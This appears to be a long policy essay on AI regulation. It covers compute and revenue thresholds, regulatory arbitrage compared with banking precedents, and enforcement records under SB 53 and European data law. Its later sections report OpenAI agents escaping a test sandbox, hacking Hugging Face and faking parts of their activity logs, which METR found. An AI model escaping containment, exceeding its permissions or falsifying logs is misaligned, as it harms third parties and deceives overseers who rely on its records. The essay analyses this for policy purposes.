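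California may soon extend its AI rules to more companies. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Yet SB 53 also reserves its full duties for large developers. On 18 November 2026, his administration published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to order a model shut down in an emergency.

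If the legislature agreed, the start-up in the table would probably be covered. The bookkeeping company might be too, depending on what counts as an AI company, and independent testing could cost it more than it earns. A hobbyist wouldn't be covered, because a hobbyist isn't a company. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and co-authors (2026), treats which companies to cover as one of the design choices that will shape how California handles AI risks for years.

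### Tracing incidents back to their makers

The best test of a threshold would be a record of serious incidents that listed, for each one, who trained the model and with how much computing power, who built the agent, who was using it, and whether the model was closed or downloaded. Investigators would also have to judge what went wrong. If 80 out of 100 serious incidents came from faults that a large developer could have found before release, a spending threshold would achieve most of what its supporters want. It would be in the wrong place if 80 came from permissions that small deployers had granted carelessly, even if all 100 agents ran on models from three companies.

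No state has such a record, and the existing reporting rules won't produce one. The Hugging Face break-in involved one of the largest developers in the world, but California said it didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). KQED attributes this to the law's focus on death, injury and catastrophic harm, and to an exclusion for safety tests. It also found in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. Other companies may have had no escapes, or may not have disclosed them.

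Regulators could learn more about computing power at little expense. Each developer could confidentially tell the state how many operations it used for every model it released in 2026, and an independent tester could measure each model's skill at hacking, deception and other dangerous tasks. If several of the ten most dangerous models fell below 10^26 operations, the threshold would have failed to serve its statutory purpose. Kaplan's statement suggests this is likely, but he described only one company's models, in general terms, and gave no figure for each.

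The relevant gap between closed and open models is the one in each dangerous skill, and what people do before it closes matters too. Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity is a start. A regulator could warn a few hundred hospitals and banks when a closed model learned to exploit a common weakness, then check how many had fixed it by the time a downloadable model could do the same. If most had, rules for the largest developers would be valuable as an early warning, even though the ability still spread.

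## Which approach is easier to avoid

A developer avoids California's law if it plans a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations and trims it by 5% to get under the threshold, but not if it trains a strong model with 6 × 10^25 operations because its methods have improved. Officials would see much the same thing in both cases, a model that the law doesn't cover, and could tell them apart only by finding out why the company chose that size.

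Lawyers call the second developer's move regulatory arbitrage. *Banking, Technology, and Instability* (Awrey, 2026) follows the legal scholar Victor Fleischer in defining it as a business strategy that cuts the cost of complying with rules while leaving the firm's core activities and economics much the same. It is often legal, because the company arranges to fall outside the rule.

Fleischer describes three conditions that create an opportunity to avoid regulation. Two sets of rules may treat the same activity differently, as Illinois and a neighbouring state might treat a therapy agent. One set of rules may put identical transactions in different categories, so that the same tip about a fund counts as advice from one company and as information from another. The rules may also change over time, which gives a developer a reason to release a model in New York before the RAISE Act takes effect.

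### Avoiding a rule on the activity

The easiest way to avoid the rules is to change how the service is described. A company can call its savings agent a "money coach" and state that nothing the agent writes is advice. The legal response, known as substance over form, is to judge a service by what it does and ignore what its provider calls it. The FCA took this view of agents in November 2026, and the approach works well when an agent still tells people to buy a particular fund.

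Regulating an agent by what it does works less well when a company changes the service slightly as well as its label. Suppose an investment agent shows a customer three funds in order of cost and mentions that people with similar savings often pick the first. A regulator would have to decide whether that is a recommendation, and the agent may word it differently in the next conversation. If the agent only gives information, the company has complied, whatever its motive.

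A company can also run the agent from a country that doesn't regulate advice. Legislators can base the rule on where the customer is, as the EU's AI Act partly does. The law then applies to the company, but the regulator may still have no office to inspect or bank account to freeze.

Splitting the activity suits agents especially well, because software can pass a task from one company to another for almost nothing. Suppose an authorised firm would handle the woman's £20,000 for a fee of £200 and spend £50 of that on checking that the fund suits her. Three companies could run the same errand between them:

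- The first runs a chat assistant, which asks about her life and puts her in a category such as "thirties, cautious, a lot of cash".
- The second publishes a table that ranks funds for each category by cost and past returns.
- The third has permission to arrange purchases, and buys the fund at the top of the table once she approves the order.

The three companies also charge her £200 in total, and they spend £15 on passing data and payments between them. They avoid the £50 cost of the check, so together they make £35 more from her than the authorised firm would, or £3.5 million more from 100,000 customers. If the fund then loses money, each company can say it never told her the fund was suitable, because the first didn't name a fund, the second didn't know she existed, and the third followed her order.

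British law is better suited to this than a law that covers only personal recommendations, because its wider test for unauthorised companies puts the second company at risk. That company would probably argue that a table of costs and returns is only information.

A regulator could also treat the three companies as one service. That would be fairly easy if they had the same owner or a contract dividing the £200. It would be much harder if the woman's assistant had found the table and the purchasing service by itself that afternoon, from dozens on offer, because nobody would have planned the arrangement.

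Companies also have honest reasons to divide work. Awrey lists several, including leaving a task to a specialist, and he finds it extremely difficult to separate their effects from those of arbitrage. A legislature could avoid the question of motive by requiring whichever company places the order to check that the fund is suitable. Companies would then save nothing by splitting the work, but a customer who already knew what she wanted might have to pay £50 for a check she didn't need.

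### Borrowing a bank's exemption

American lenders have been splitting a regulated activity with banks since the 1990s. Many states limit the interest that a lender can charge, but federal law largely exempts banks from limits set by states other than their own. In what critics call a "rent-a-bank" arrangement, a lender without a bank licence finds and screens the borrowers, a partner bank makes the loans, and the lender then buys them.

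Suppose a state caps interest at 36% a year and the partner bank's home state has no cap. The lender could charge at most $360 in interest on a one-year loan of $1,000 if it made the loan itself. It could charge $900 by going through the bank, even if the bank owned the loan for only two days.

In substance, the company without the licence is making the loan. The legal scholar Adam Levitin, whom Awrey cites, observes that the bank follows this company's instructions on whom to lend to, and the company takes on most of the financial risk. Yet the law treats the bank as the "true lender", so the state's cap doesn't apply. Payday lenders pioneered the method, and it has since spread to small business loans and online lending. Levitin thinks it exploits an assumption in financial rules that a single firm provides the whole product.

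An interest cap is an activity-based rule, and lenders avoid it here through its exemption for one type of organisation. Companies could avoid rules on AI agents in the same way. If a state banned AI therapy but exempted hospitals, an app company could pay a small hospital to put its name on the app. The Illinois law is harder to avoid this way because it also limits what licensed therapists may do with AI.

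### Dividing $1.6 billion by two

Suppose an AI developer spends $1.6 billion a year on research, and a legislature adopts Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law with its $1 billion threshold. The developer then splits the spending equally between two affiliates, at $800 million each. The sample law covers "an individual or entity" that spends more than the threshold, so on a literal reading it covers neither affiliate.

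Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee this objection and answer that other areas of law have dealt with similar tricks. The simplest tool they mention is a common-control test, which treats companies under the same control as one. Here it would add the two sums of $800 million together and put the developer back over the threshold. The California, New York and Illinois laws already do something similar by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

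| How the developer arranges the research | Does the law apply if it looks at each company alone? | Does it apply if it adds up companies under common control? |
|---|---|---|
| One company spends $1.6 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Two wholly owned affiliates spend $800 million each | No | Yes |
| The developer spends $800 million and uses the work of an independent laboratory that spends $800 million of its own investors' money | No | No |
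| The developer spends $800 million in cash and gets computing worth $800 million in exchange for shares | Depends on whether paying in shares counts as spending | Depends on whether paying in shares counts as spending |

How easy it is to avoid a test of common control depends on how the law defines control. If control means owning more than half of the voting shares, the developer could sell 60% of one affiliate to outside investors and still receive all its research under a contract. American banking law has a wider test, which also counts a "controlling influence" over another company as control. That test is harder to avoid, but companies may find it harder to know in advance whether the law covers them.

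The other tools are weaker for this purpose. A court that pierces the corporate veil holds a company's owners liable for its debts or wrongs, usually because they have abused the legal separation between themselves and the company. This might help a victim collect compensation from the parent company, but it wouldn't make either affiliate write a safety plan beforehand. Substantive consolidation pools the assets and debts of related companies in a bankruptcy, so it is of little use while the developer is solvent. Labour law's integrated enterprise test is more useful. It determines whether companies that are separate on paper operate as one business, and a legislature could copy it into an AI statute.

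Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tools to work even better for AI than elsewhere, because so few companies are at the frontier that a bad-faith attempt to avoid the law would be obvious. This argument is convincing for the two wholly owned affiliates but less so for the independent laboratory, because the law wouldn't apply to that arrangement even though everyone could see it.

A revenue threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose a small developer trains a model above 10^26 operations, and a large software company sells access to it for $1.2 billion a year. The software company keeps $800 million and pays the developer $400 million. The developer's revenue is below the $500 million threshold in the three state laws, so it escapes their full duties. The software company hasn't trained a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer. If the two were one company, the full duties would apply.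 Accountants might make the developer record the whole $1.2 billion as revenue if the software company were only its sales agent, but a careful contract could probably prevent that.

### Small banks and large card programmes

Financial technology companies already use partners this way. When an American pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the bank that issued the card. The Dodd-Frank Act led to a cap on these fees, but banks are exempt if they and their affiliates have less than $10 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Average Interchange Fee per Transaction Chart* (2025) puts the average fee in 2024 at 23 cents for capped transactions and 51 cents for exempt ones. A customer who makes 30 purchases a month would therefore bring in about $100 more a year through an exempt bank, and a million such customers would bring in about $100 million more.

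Chime, a banking app, has no banking licence and relies on two partner banks to hold its customers' accounts and issue their cards. In its annual report for 2025, Chime told investors that it earns most of its revenue from card fees and depends in part on its partners staying exempt. It also warned that its own growth could push them over the limit.

One of the two partners had $9.4 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to The Bancorp's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It is the country's sixth-largest issuer of debit cards and largest issuer of prepaid cards. Its cards handled $178 billion that year, about nineteen times its assets, and 91% of its deposits came from its business with fintech companies. It therefore counts as small under an asset test, even though it is one of the country's largest banks by the activity that the cap regulates.

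The bank has openly planned to stay under the limit. On an investor call transcribed by MarketBeat (2024), management said its strategy included keeping the balance sheet below $10 billion by moving assets and liabilities off it. The rating agency KBRA also refers to an assumed $10 billion cap on the bank's assets because of the card-fee rule.

Adding up affiliates doesn't help here, because Chime deals with its partner banks by contract. When one small bank is close to its limit, a fintech company can look for another. S&P Global counts more than 50 American institutions, many with less than $10 billion in assets, that serve fintech companies.

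The share of the card market that has moved for this reason is less certain. According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, exempt banks' share of debit card transactions rose six percentage points between 2011 and 2023, to 38.8%. That figure includes small banks with no fintech partners.

The arrangement is legal, and Congress exempted small banks deliberately, but customers can be less protected than they expect. Awrey points out that when a fintech company goes bankrupt, its customers may struggle to get their money back even if an insured bank holds it.

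### How much activity moves

Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and so escape much of bank regulation, nearly doubled their share of new US home loans between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) estimated how much of this growth was due to regulation and how much to better technology.

The study examined four changes that burdened banks: tighter capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, a wave of lawsuits over mortgages, and the closure of one supervisor, whose banks moved to another. These changes affected some parts of the country more than others, so the study could compare how lending changed where the new burden was heavy with how it changed elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. Banks cut lending more where the burden was heavier,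 and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

Buchak and colleagues then built a mathematical model of the mortgage market and used it to attribute about 60% of the growth in shadow banks to regulation and about 30% to technology. The comparison between places is good evidence that regulation moved lending. The 60% is less certain because it depends on the model's assumptions about how borrowers and lenders behave. It also includes growth at lenders that expanded when banks withdrew, so it doesn't mean 60% of the growth came from companies deliberately reorganizing to avoid regulation.

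Online lenders in the study charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, apparently for a more convenient service. Customers may choose the less regulated provider because they like the product, and the same could easily happen with AI agents.

### Staying just below the line

Other researchers have studied whether banks limit their growth to stay below a size threshold. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016) explains that under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banks above $10 billion in assets faced annual stress tests and examinations by the consumer finance regulator, as well as the cap on card fees. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (2018), Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found that banks just below the Act's thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly. Investors' reactions also implied that they expected regulation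 to cost banks above the thresholds more.

A slow-growing bank might have other reasons for staying small, so a change in the threshold is a better test. The Act had imposed stricter rules at $50 billion. In 2019 regulators removed that threshold and introduced new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compared bank sizes before and after the change, using quarterly data from 2016 to 2023.

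Before the thresholds changed, about three quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion, compared with half if banks had been evenly spread. Afterwards, the cluster below $50 billion shrank, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. A new cluster formed below $100 billion, mostly around $90 billion, and a fainter one below $250 billion. Because the clusters moved when the thresholds did, regulation is the most likely explanation.

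The thresholds didn't stop banks from growing, however. Four banks grew past $100 billion in the years before the change and five in the years after it. Two grew past $250 billion before the change and four after it. The Cleveland Fed draws no firm conclusion from so few crossings, and it notes that pandemic savings and inflation were making banks bigger anyway.

The costs that banks were avoiding seem modest. By one estimate cited by the Cleveland Fed, the Dodd-Frank rules cost a bank just above $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year. Only about $1 million of that, or 0.002% of the bank's assets, came from the rules that began at $50 billion. Researchers inferred the estimate from the clustering, so it reflects what banks seemed willing to give up to stay small, which may differ from what they spent on compliance.

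The incentive to stay under a threshold depends partly on how much regulation increases there. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes many thresholds in American bank regulation. For instance, governance and auditing rules tighten at $500 million and again at $1 billion, and banks below $5 billion file simpler quarterly reports. Smaller increases give a bank less reason to stop growing, though having many thresholds also gives it more of them to stay under. The state AI laws have far fewer thresholds, and most of their duties begin at once when a frontier developer's revenue passes $500 million.

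A company's incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on what it must give up to do so. A developer that cuts 5% of the computing from a training run probably loses very little capability. A developer that holds its revenue at $499 million to stay under a $500 million threshold has to turn away every further customer, which would not be worthwhile if the full duties cost it $5 million a year. Computing thresholds are therefore probably the easiest to stay under by changing the work itself, while revenue thresholds are easier to avoid by sharing sales with a partner.

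Using both kinds of rule prevents some of these ways of avoiding regulation. Sharing the savings errand among three companies doesn't reduce any developer's research budget, and dividing a developer in two doesn't change whether its agent recommends a fund. A partner can still get around both rules if it is small and holds an exemption. Aiming the strictest rules only at large organisations also creates a risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* mentions that risky activities could move to less regulated institutions, which would make the system as a whole more dangerous.

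### What AI companies have done

Some AI companies have responded to regulation by keeping a product out of a market. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its terms did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use them. Meta had said in 2024 that it would hold back models like these, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. The terms still let people in the EU use products built on the models, so a company in Singapore could build an agent on Llama 4 and offer it to customers in Paris, although the AI Act might then apply to that company.

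This proves that Meta withheld a product and blamed regulation, but not that it engaged in arbitrage in Fleischer's sense, because Meta gave up part of its market instead of supplying the same product under lighter rules.

Two apps responded differently to the Illinois therapy law, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. Ash shut out users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. Earkick stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care". Earkick may have changed the label to avoid the law, but that is an inference. It had previously avoided the language of therapy, and adopted it only after users began using it in reviews. Proving regulatory arbitrage would require showing that the chatbot still did what Illinois calls therapy.

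Anthropic's motive is also hard to establish. Most of its 2026 models are below the computing threshold, which is as consistent with avoidance as with better training methods, but nothing in Kaplan's statement suggests that Anthropic chose any model's size with the threshold in mind. An accusation of avoidance would need evidence such as an internal plan to cut a training run short for legal reasons.

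The FCA's November warning about labels is also weak evidence, because it was guidance for a whole industry and not a finding against a particular company.

### How to measure arbitrage by AI companies

Changes of label are the easiest to study, because a researcher can compare what a company calls its agent with what the agent does. To study the Illinois law, a researcher could have test users hold the same fifty conversations with each of 200 mental health apps, both in Illinois and in a state without such a law. Archived web pages would show how each company described its app before August 2025. Suppose 40 of the apps had dropped the word "therapy". Licensed therapists who didn't know which apps those were could then judge the conversations. If 30 of the 40 still offered treatment for depression to users in Illinois, that would be strong evidence of arbitrage. If most had stopped offering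 it there, the law would have changed the service as well as the label.

To detect avoidance of a computing threshold, a state could ask developers to report confidentially how many operations they planned for each model and how many they used. A cluster of models at 9 × 10^25 operations would be suspicious, particularly if it moved when the legislature changed the threshold. Efficient training could also produce a cluster, but it wouldn't explain why several companies reduced the computing they planned to use just after a law passed.

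Revenue and spending thresholds need a different method. The Cleveland Fed struggled to draw conclusions from four or five banks crossing a threshold, and the United States has about as many frontier developers. Officials would learn more by reading each developer's contracts. New York and Illinois will collect statements of ownership, and they could also ask for every agreement under which another company sells the developer's model or pays for the developer's research, including the sums and the date. A contract signed two months before a law took effect, with no change in who did the work, would deserve a closer look.

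Payment records could show whether companies are splitting up financial advice. The FCA could sample 10,000 fund purchases made through agents and record which company asked about the customer's circumstances, which one named the fund, which one placed the order, and how they shared the fee. It could repeat this a year after any rule change. If the share of purchases involving three companies rose from 5% to 40% while customers' fees stayed the same and fewer customers got a suitability check, the FCA would have good reason to put the duty on whoever places the order.

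## What enforcement has shown

Even a rule that companies find hard to avoid achieves little if nobody checks whether they comply. American banking is an unusually good place to test how much checking matters, because two sets of officials take turns examining the same banks under the same rules.

### One bank, two examiners

A state-chartered American bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. At many of these banks, state and federal examiners take turns carrying out inspections, which are 12 or 18 months apart. Each inspection ends with a confidential rating from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), based on factors such as the bank's capital, loans and management.

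Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared these ratings in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), using inspections between 1996 and 2010. The calendar determined which supervisor inspected a bank next, so they could compare each bank's federal ratings with its state ratings. Comparing federally supervised banks with different, state-supervised banks would have been misleading, since a weak bank might choose the supervisor it expected to be gentler.

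Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset these downgrades by raising ratings more often. When federal examiners were in charge, the same banks reported worse loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios. In states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid.

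The finding about failures is weaker than the one about ratings, because states differ in many ways besides their examiners. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency to state officials' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to a lack of resources. They found no sign that officials were lenient with banks in the hope of working for them later.

The rules were the same at every inspection, but their effect depended on who applied them. A legislature that has chosen between activity-based and entity-based rules therefore still has to decide who will enforce them. For example, the frontier AI laws of California and New York have nearly the same text, but California sends incident reports to its emergency services office, while New York relies on its financial regulator. The two laws could therefore work quite differently in practice.

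Supervising an agent may also be harder than supervising a bank. Reed and colleagues warn that one breach by an agent is weak evidence of whether that agent, or a similar one, will repeat it. An examiner who finds careless lending can tell the bank to change its lending policy, but an agent's mistake may not come from any policy.

### A rule that lasted four months

Payment apps are an example of an industry with legal duties but no routine examinations. American law already required the apps to investigate when customers reported payments they hadn't authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could sue an app company for breaking that law, but it had no general power to send examiners into most large apps to look for problems.

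In November 2024 the Bureau issued a rule to change this. Under the rule, it would have supervised nonbank companies whose general-purpose payment apps handled more than 50 million US-dollar transactions a year. The Bureau expected the rule to cover seven companies, which together handled about 98% of the transactions in that market. An activity and its scale determined whether the rule applied, but the Bureau would then have supervised the company. The rule added no new duties on how companies must treat customers.

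Two technology trade groups sued, arguing that the Bureau hadn't identified a risk to consumers that justified the rule. Congress then repealed the rule under a law that lets it overturn recent regulations, and President Trump signed the repeal on 9 May 2025, four months after the rule took effect. The Bureau can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

Four months was too short to show whether examiners would have found anything. The duties themselves survived, and the Bureau had just enforced them in January 2025, when it ordered Block, the company behind Cash App, to refund customers up to $120 million and pay a $55 million penalty over weak handling of fraud. An examiner might have spotted the problem before so many customers lost money, although nobody can prove that.

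The repeal matters for agents that move money because a legislature can keep every consumer protection and still remove the checks on compliance. Removing the checks is probably easier politically than repealing the protections, since customers are unlikely to notice.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Share trading is the nearest precedent for regulating autonomous software, because trading programs have long sent orders without a person approving each one. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, which covers any broker that can send orders straight to an exchange or lets its customers do so. The broker must have automatic checks that review each order before it reaches the exchange and block any that appears mistaken or would exceed a set limit. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control those checks itself, even if a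 customer wrote the trading program. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

These controls failed disastrously at Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in US shares, on 1 August 2012. Knight had updated the program that sent out its orders, but a technician didn't copy the new code to one of eight servers. The update reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. The switch started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started the old function, which kept sending orders because Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades.

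In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, and a rival took it over the following year. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.

In October 2013 the SEC brought its first case under the market access rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders just before they left its systems. Knight's limits on its total exposure weren't connected to the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, and its procedures didn't require a second technician to review the installation.

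The SEC didn't have to show that anyone at Knight intended the trades. It also didn't have to decide whether to blame the technician, the programmers or the software, because the rule put the duty on the broker with access to the exchange. The rule applies to an activity and specifies who bears the duty, and a legislature could copy that approach for AI agents. A bank that accepts payment orders from agents controls access to the payment system much as a broker controls access to an exchange.

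The SEC's market access rule had been in force for about a year, but it didn't prevent Knight Capital from losing more than $460 million through faulty trading software in 2012. The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of that loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers. An AI agent's mistakes often cost other people money, not the company that runs it. A company that loses nothing when its agent empties a stranger's account would need to face a larger penalty, or a duty to compensate the victim, to have the same reason to be careful.

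A later British case suggests that even incomplete checks are worthwhile. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. They could examine its controls in detail because Citigroup was an authorised firm under continuing supervision.

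### Blaming the software

European data protection law makes it hard for a company to argue that its software, not the company, made an unlawful decision. The law applies to almost anyone who processes personal data, and it places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process it. Reed and colleagues reason that a controller that lets an AI system work out the details has still decided how to process the data, and is therefore responsible for what the system does.

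The most direct test of regulating AI by what it does was the case of the Dutch tax authority, which used an automated scoring system to look for benefit fraud. The system marked thousands of applicants from minorities as suspects. Many had to repay money, with serious long-term effects on their lives. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, and a parliamentary inquiry supported the regulator's approach.

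Clearview AI, an American company, collected more than three billion pictures of faces from the internet so that the police could search them. Regulators in Britain, France, Italy and Greece held Clearview responsible for what its automated collection did. Clearview mainly argued that European law didn't apply to it, so the case shows more about regulators' jurisdiction than about whether a company can defend itself by saying its system acted autonomously.

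Italy's regulator temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, partly because ChatGPT was including personal data in its answers without a legal basis. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after giving users more information about their data and a way to object to its use for training. The regulator continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million at the end of 2024.

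| Case | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, UK | £7.5 million (2022) | A tribunal cancelled it in 2023; a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that UK law could apply, and sent the case back |
| Clearview AI, France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million (2023) for not obeying the order | No public sign of payment |
| Clearview AI, Italy and Greece | €20 million each (2022) | No public sign of payment |
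| Clearview AI, Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | Clearview didn't object in time, so it lost the right to appeal; no public sign of payment |
| OpenAI, Italy | €15 million (2024) | A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026 |
| Dutch tax authority | €2.75 million (2021) and €3.7 million (2022) | The fines stood |

The EU fines on Clearview add up to about €96 million. In October 2025 the privacy campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria and said European regulators had found no way to enforce their fines. Clearview has no office in the EU. People in the United States did better by suing in Clearview's home country. In March 2025 an American judge approved a settlement of claims under privacy laws, including an Illinois law on biometric data. The settlement gave a 23% stake in the company to the people whose faces Clearview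 had collected.

OpenAI changed its product within weeks of Italy's order because it didn't want to lose its Italian customers. Italy's fine took 21 months to arrive, and a court overturned it. A regulator that can control access to its market may therefore have more influence over a foreign agent company than one that can only fine it. But this works only if the company wants to be in that market, and Clearview could manage without European customers.

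A Canadian case from February 2024 is closer to the savings agent. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal said this suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the argument, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages.

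These decisions support the same conclusion, but none of them involved an agent that chose its own steps toward a goal. Reed and colleagues also find that regulators enforce duties less strictly than the wording suggests. Regulators issue guidance and tend to be lenient with organisations that follow it. They also expect organisations to have good systems for managing risk, but even these can't prevent every failure. A company whose well-supervised agent did something nobody expected would probably still be responsible, but it could use the agent's unpredictability to argue for a smaller fine.

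### The FCA's figures on unlicensed firms

In 2024 the FCA published 2,240 warnings about unauthorised firms and individuals, and authorised firms changed or withdrew 19,766 financial promotions after it intervened. The two numbers measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how effective the FCA is against each group, but they do reflect a difference in its powers. The FCA can tell an authorised firm to remove an advertisement and punish the firm for refusing. If an unauthorised firm is abroad or has no known owner, the FCA can often only warn the public.

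The FCA can also ask other companies to help remove illegal promotions. In the year after Britain extended its rules on financial promotions to crypto-assets in October 2023, the FCA issued 1,702 alerts about illegal crypto promotions. Internet companies took down more than 900 scam websites, and app stores removed 56 apps. Website takedowns were a little over half the number of alerts, so many promotions probably stayed online.

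The same method should work against an unlicensed savings agent sold through an app store, but not against one that people download and run on their own computers. None of the figures counts AI agents separately. Warnings also don't show how many unlicensed firms the FCA missed, so the figures are a better measure of the FCA's activity than of how many people it protects.

### SB 53 in its first year

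California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides the longest record of entity-based AI regulation in the United States, at less than a year. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can bring a case. By early December 2026, he had announced no penalty under the law.

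In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI didn't seem to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

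The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments for its models, including the danger of losing control of them, and the group said OpenAI hadn't done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The disclosure rules had some effect. Both accusations were possible because OpenAI had published its framework, which let outsiders compare what the company did with what it had promised. But a company that writes its own promises can write them ambiguously, and no court or regulator has publicly ruled on OpenAI's interpretation of its framework. A licensing authority such as the FCA could have asked what the framework meant before the company relied on it.

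Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group that wants stronger AI laws, had predicted this kind of problem. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August, seven months after the law took effect, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

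### An incident nobody had to report

The hearing concerned the break-in at Hugging Face, which state officials said had fallen short of SB 53's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law is so hard to apply to this case. Nobody was hurt, which left only the rule about models that deceive their developers. An incident has to meet all three of its conditions:

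- The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, but early public accounts didn't reveal whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and wasn't trying to make them attack a real company.
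- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest condition to satisfy, since the break-in did limited financial damage and was a long way from causing mass injury.

METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the argument that they deceived OpenAI. But discovering this took an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to investigate before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though reports are meant to prompt investigations. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report little more than the date and a short summary.

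The best public account came from investigators whom OpenAI chose to let in. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A bank examiner would want to ask about both, and a bank couldn't rule out those questions in advance.

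State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he has an interest in defending his bill. The bill would have required yearly independent audits, and an auditor might have noticed the weak test environment. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

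The first year is therefore stronger evidence against SB 53's reporting rules and lack of inspection than against its choice of companies. The law covered OpenAI, where the break-in began, but gave officials few ways to find out what was happening there. Ziosi and co-authors describe the law as "trust but verify", though so far the state has mostly relied on trust. They want California to strengthen outside assessment and make sure that the government hears about serious incidents.

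Europe has even less enforcement experience, because the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to strain the Act's enforcement, and they doubt that occasional checks are enough for systems that act continuously. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share the work, which could delay action while they decide who is in charge, and governments struggle to pay for enough technical expertise.

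### California v. OpenAI

Officials did eventually question OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, but they relied on much older laws. In August the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that it was leading 15 states in demanding an explanation, and suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation the same month and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

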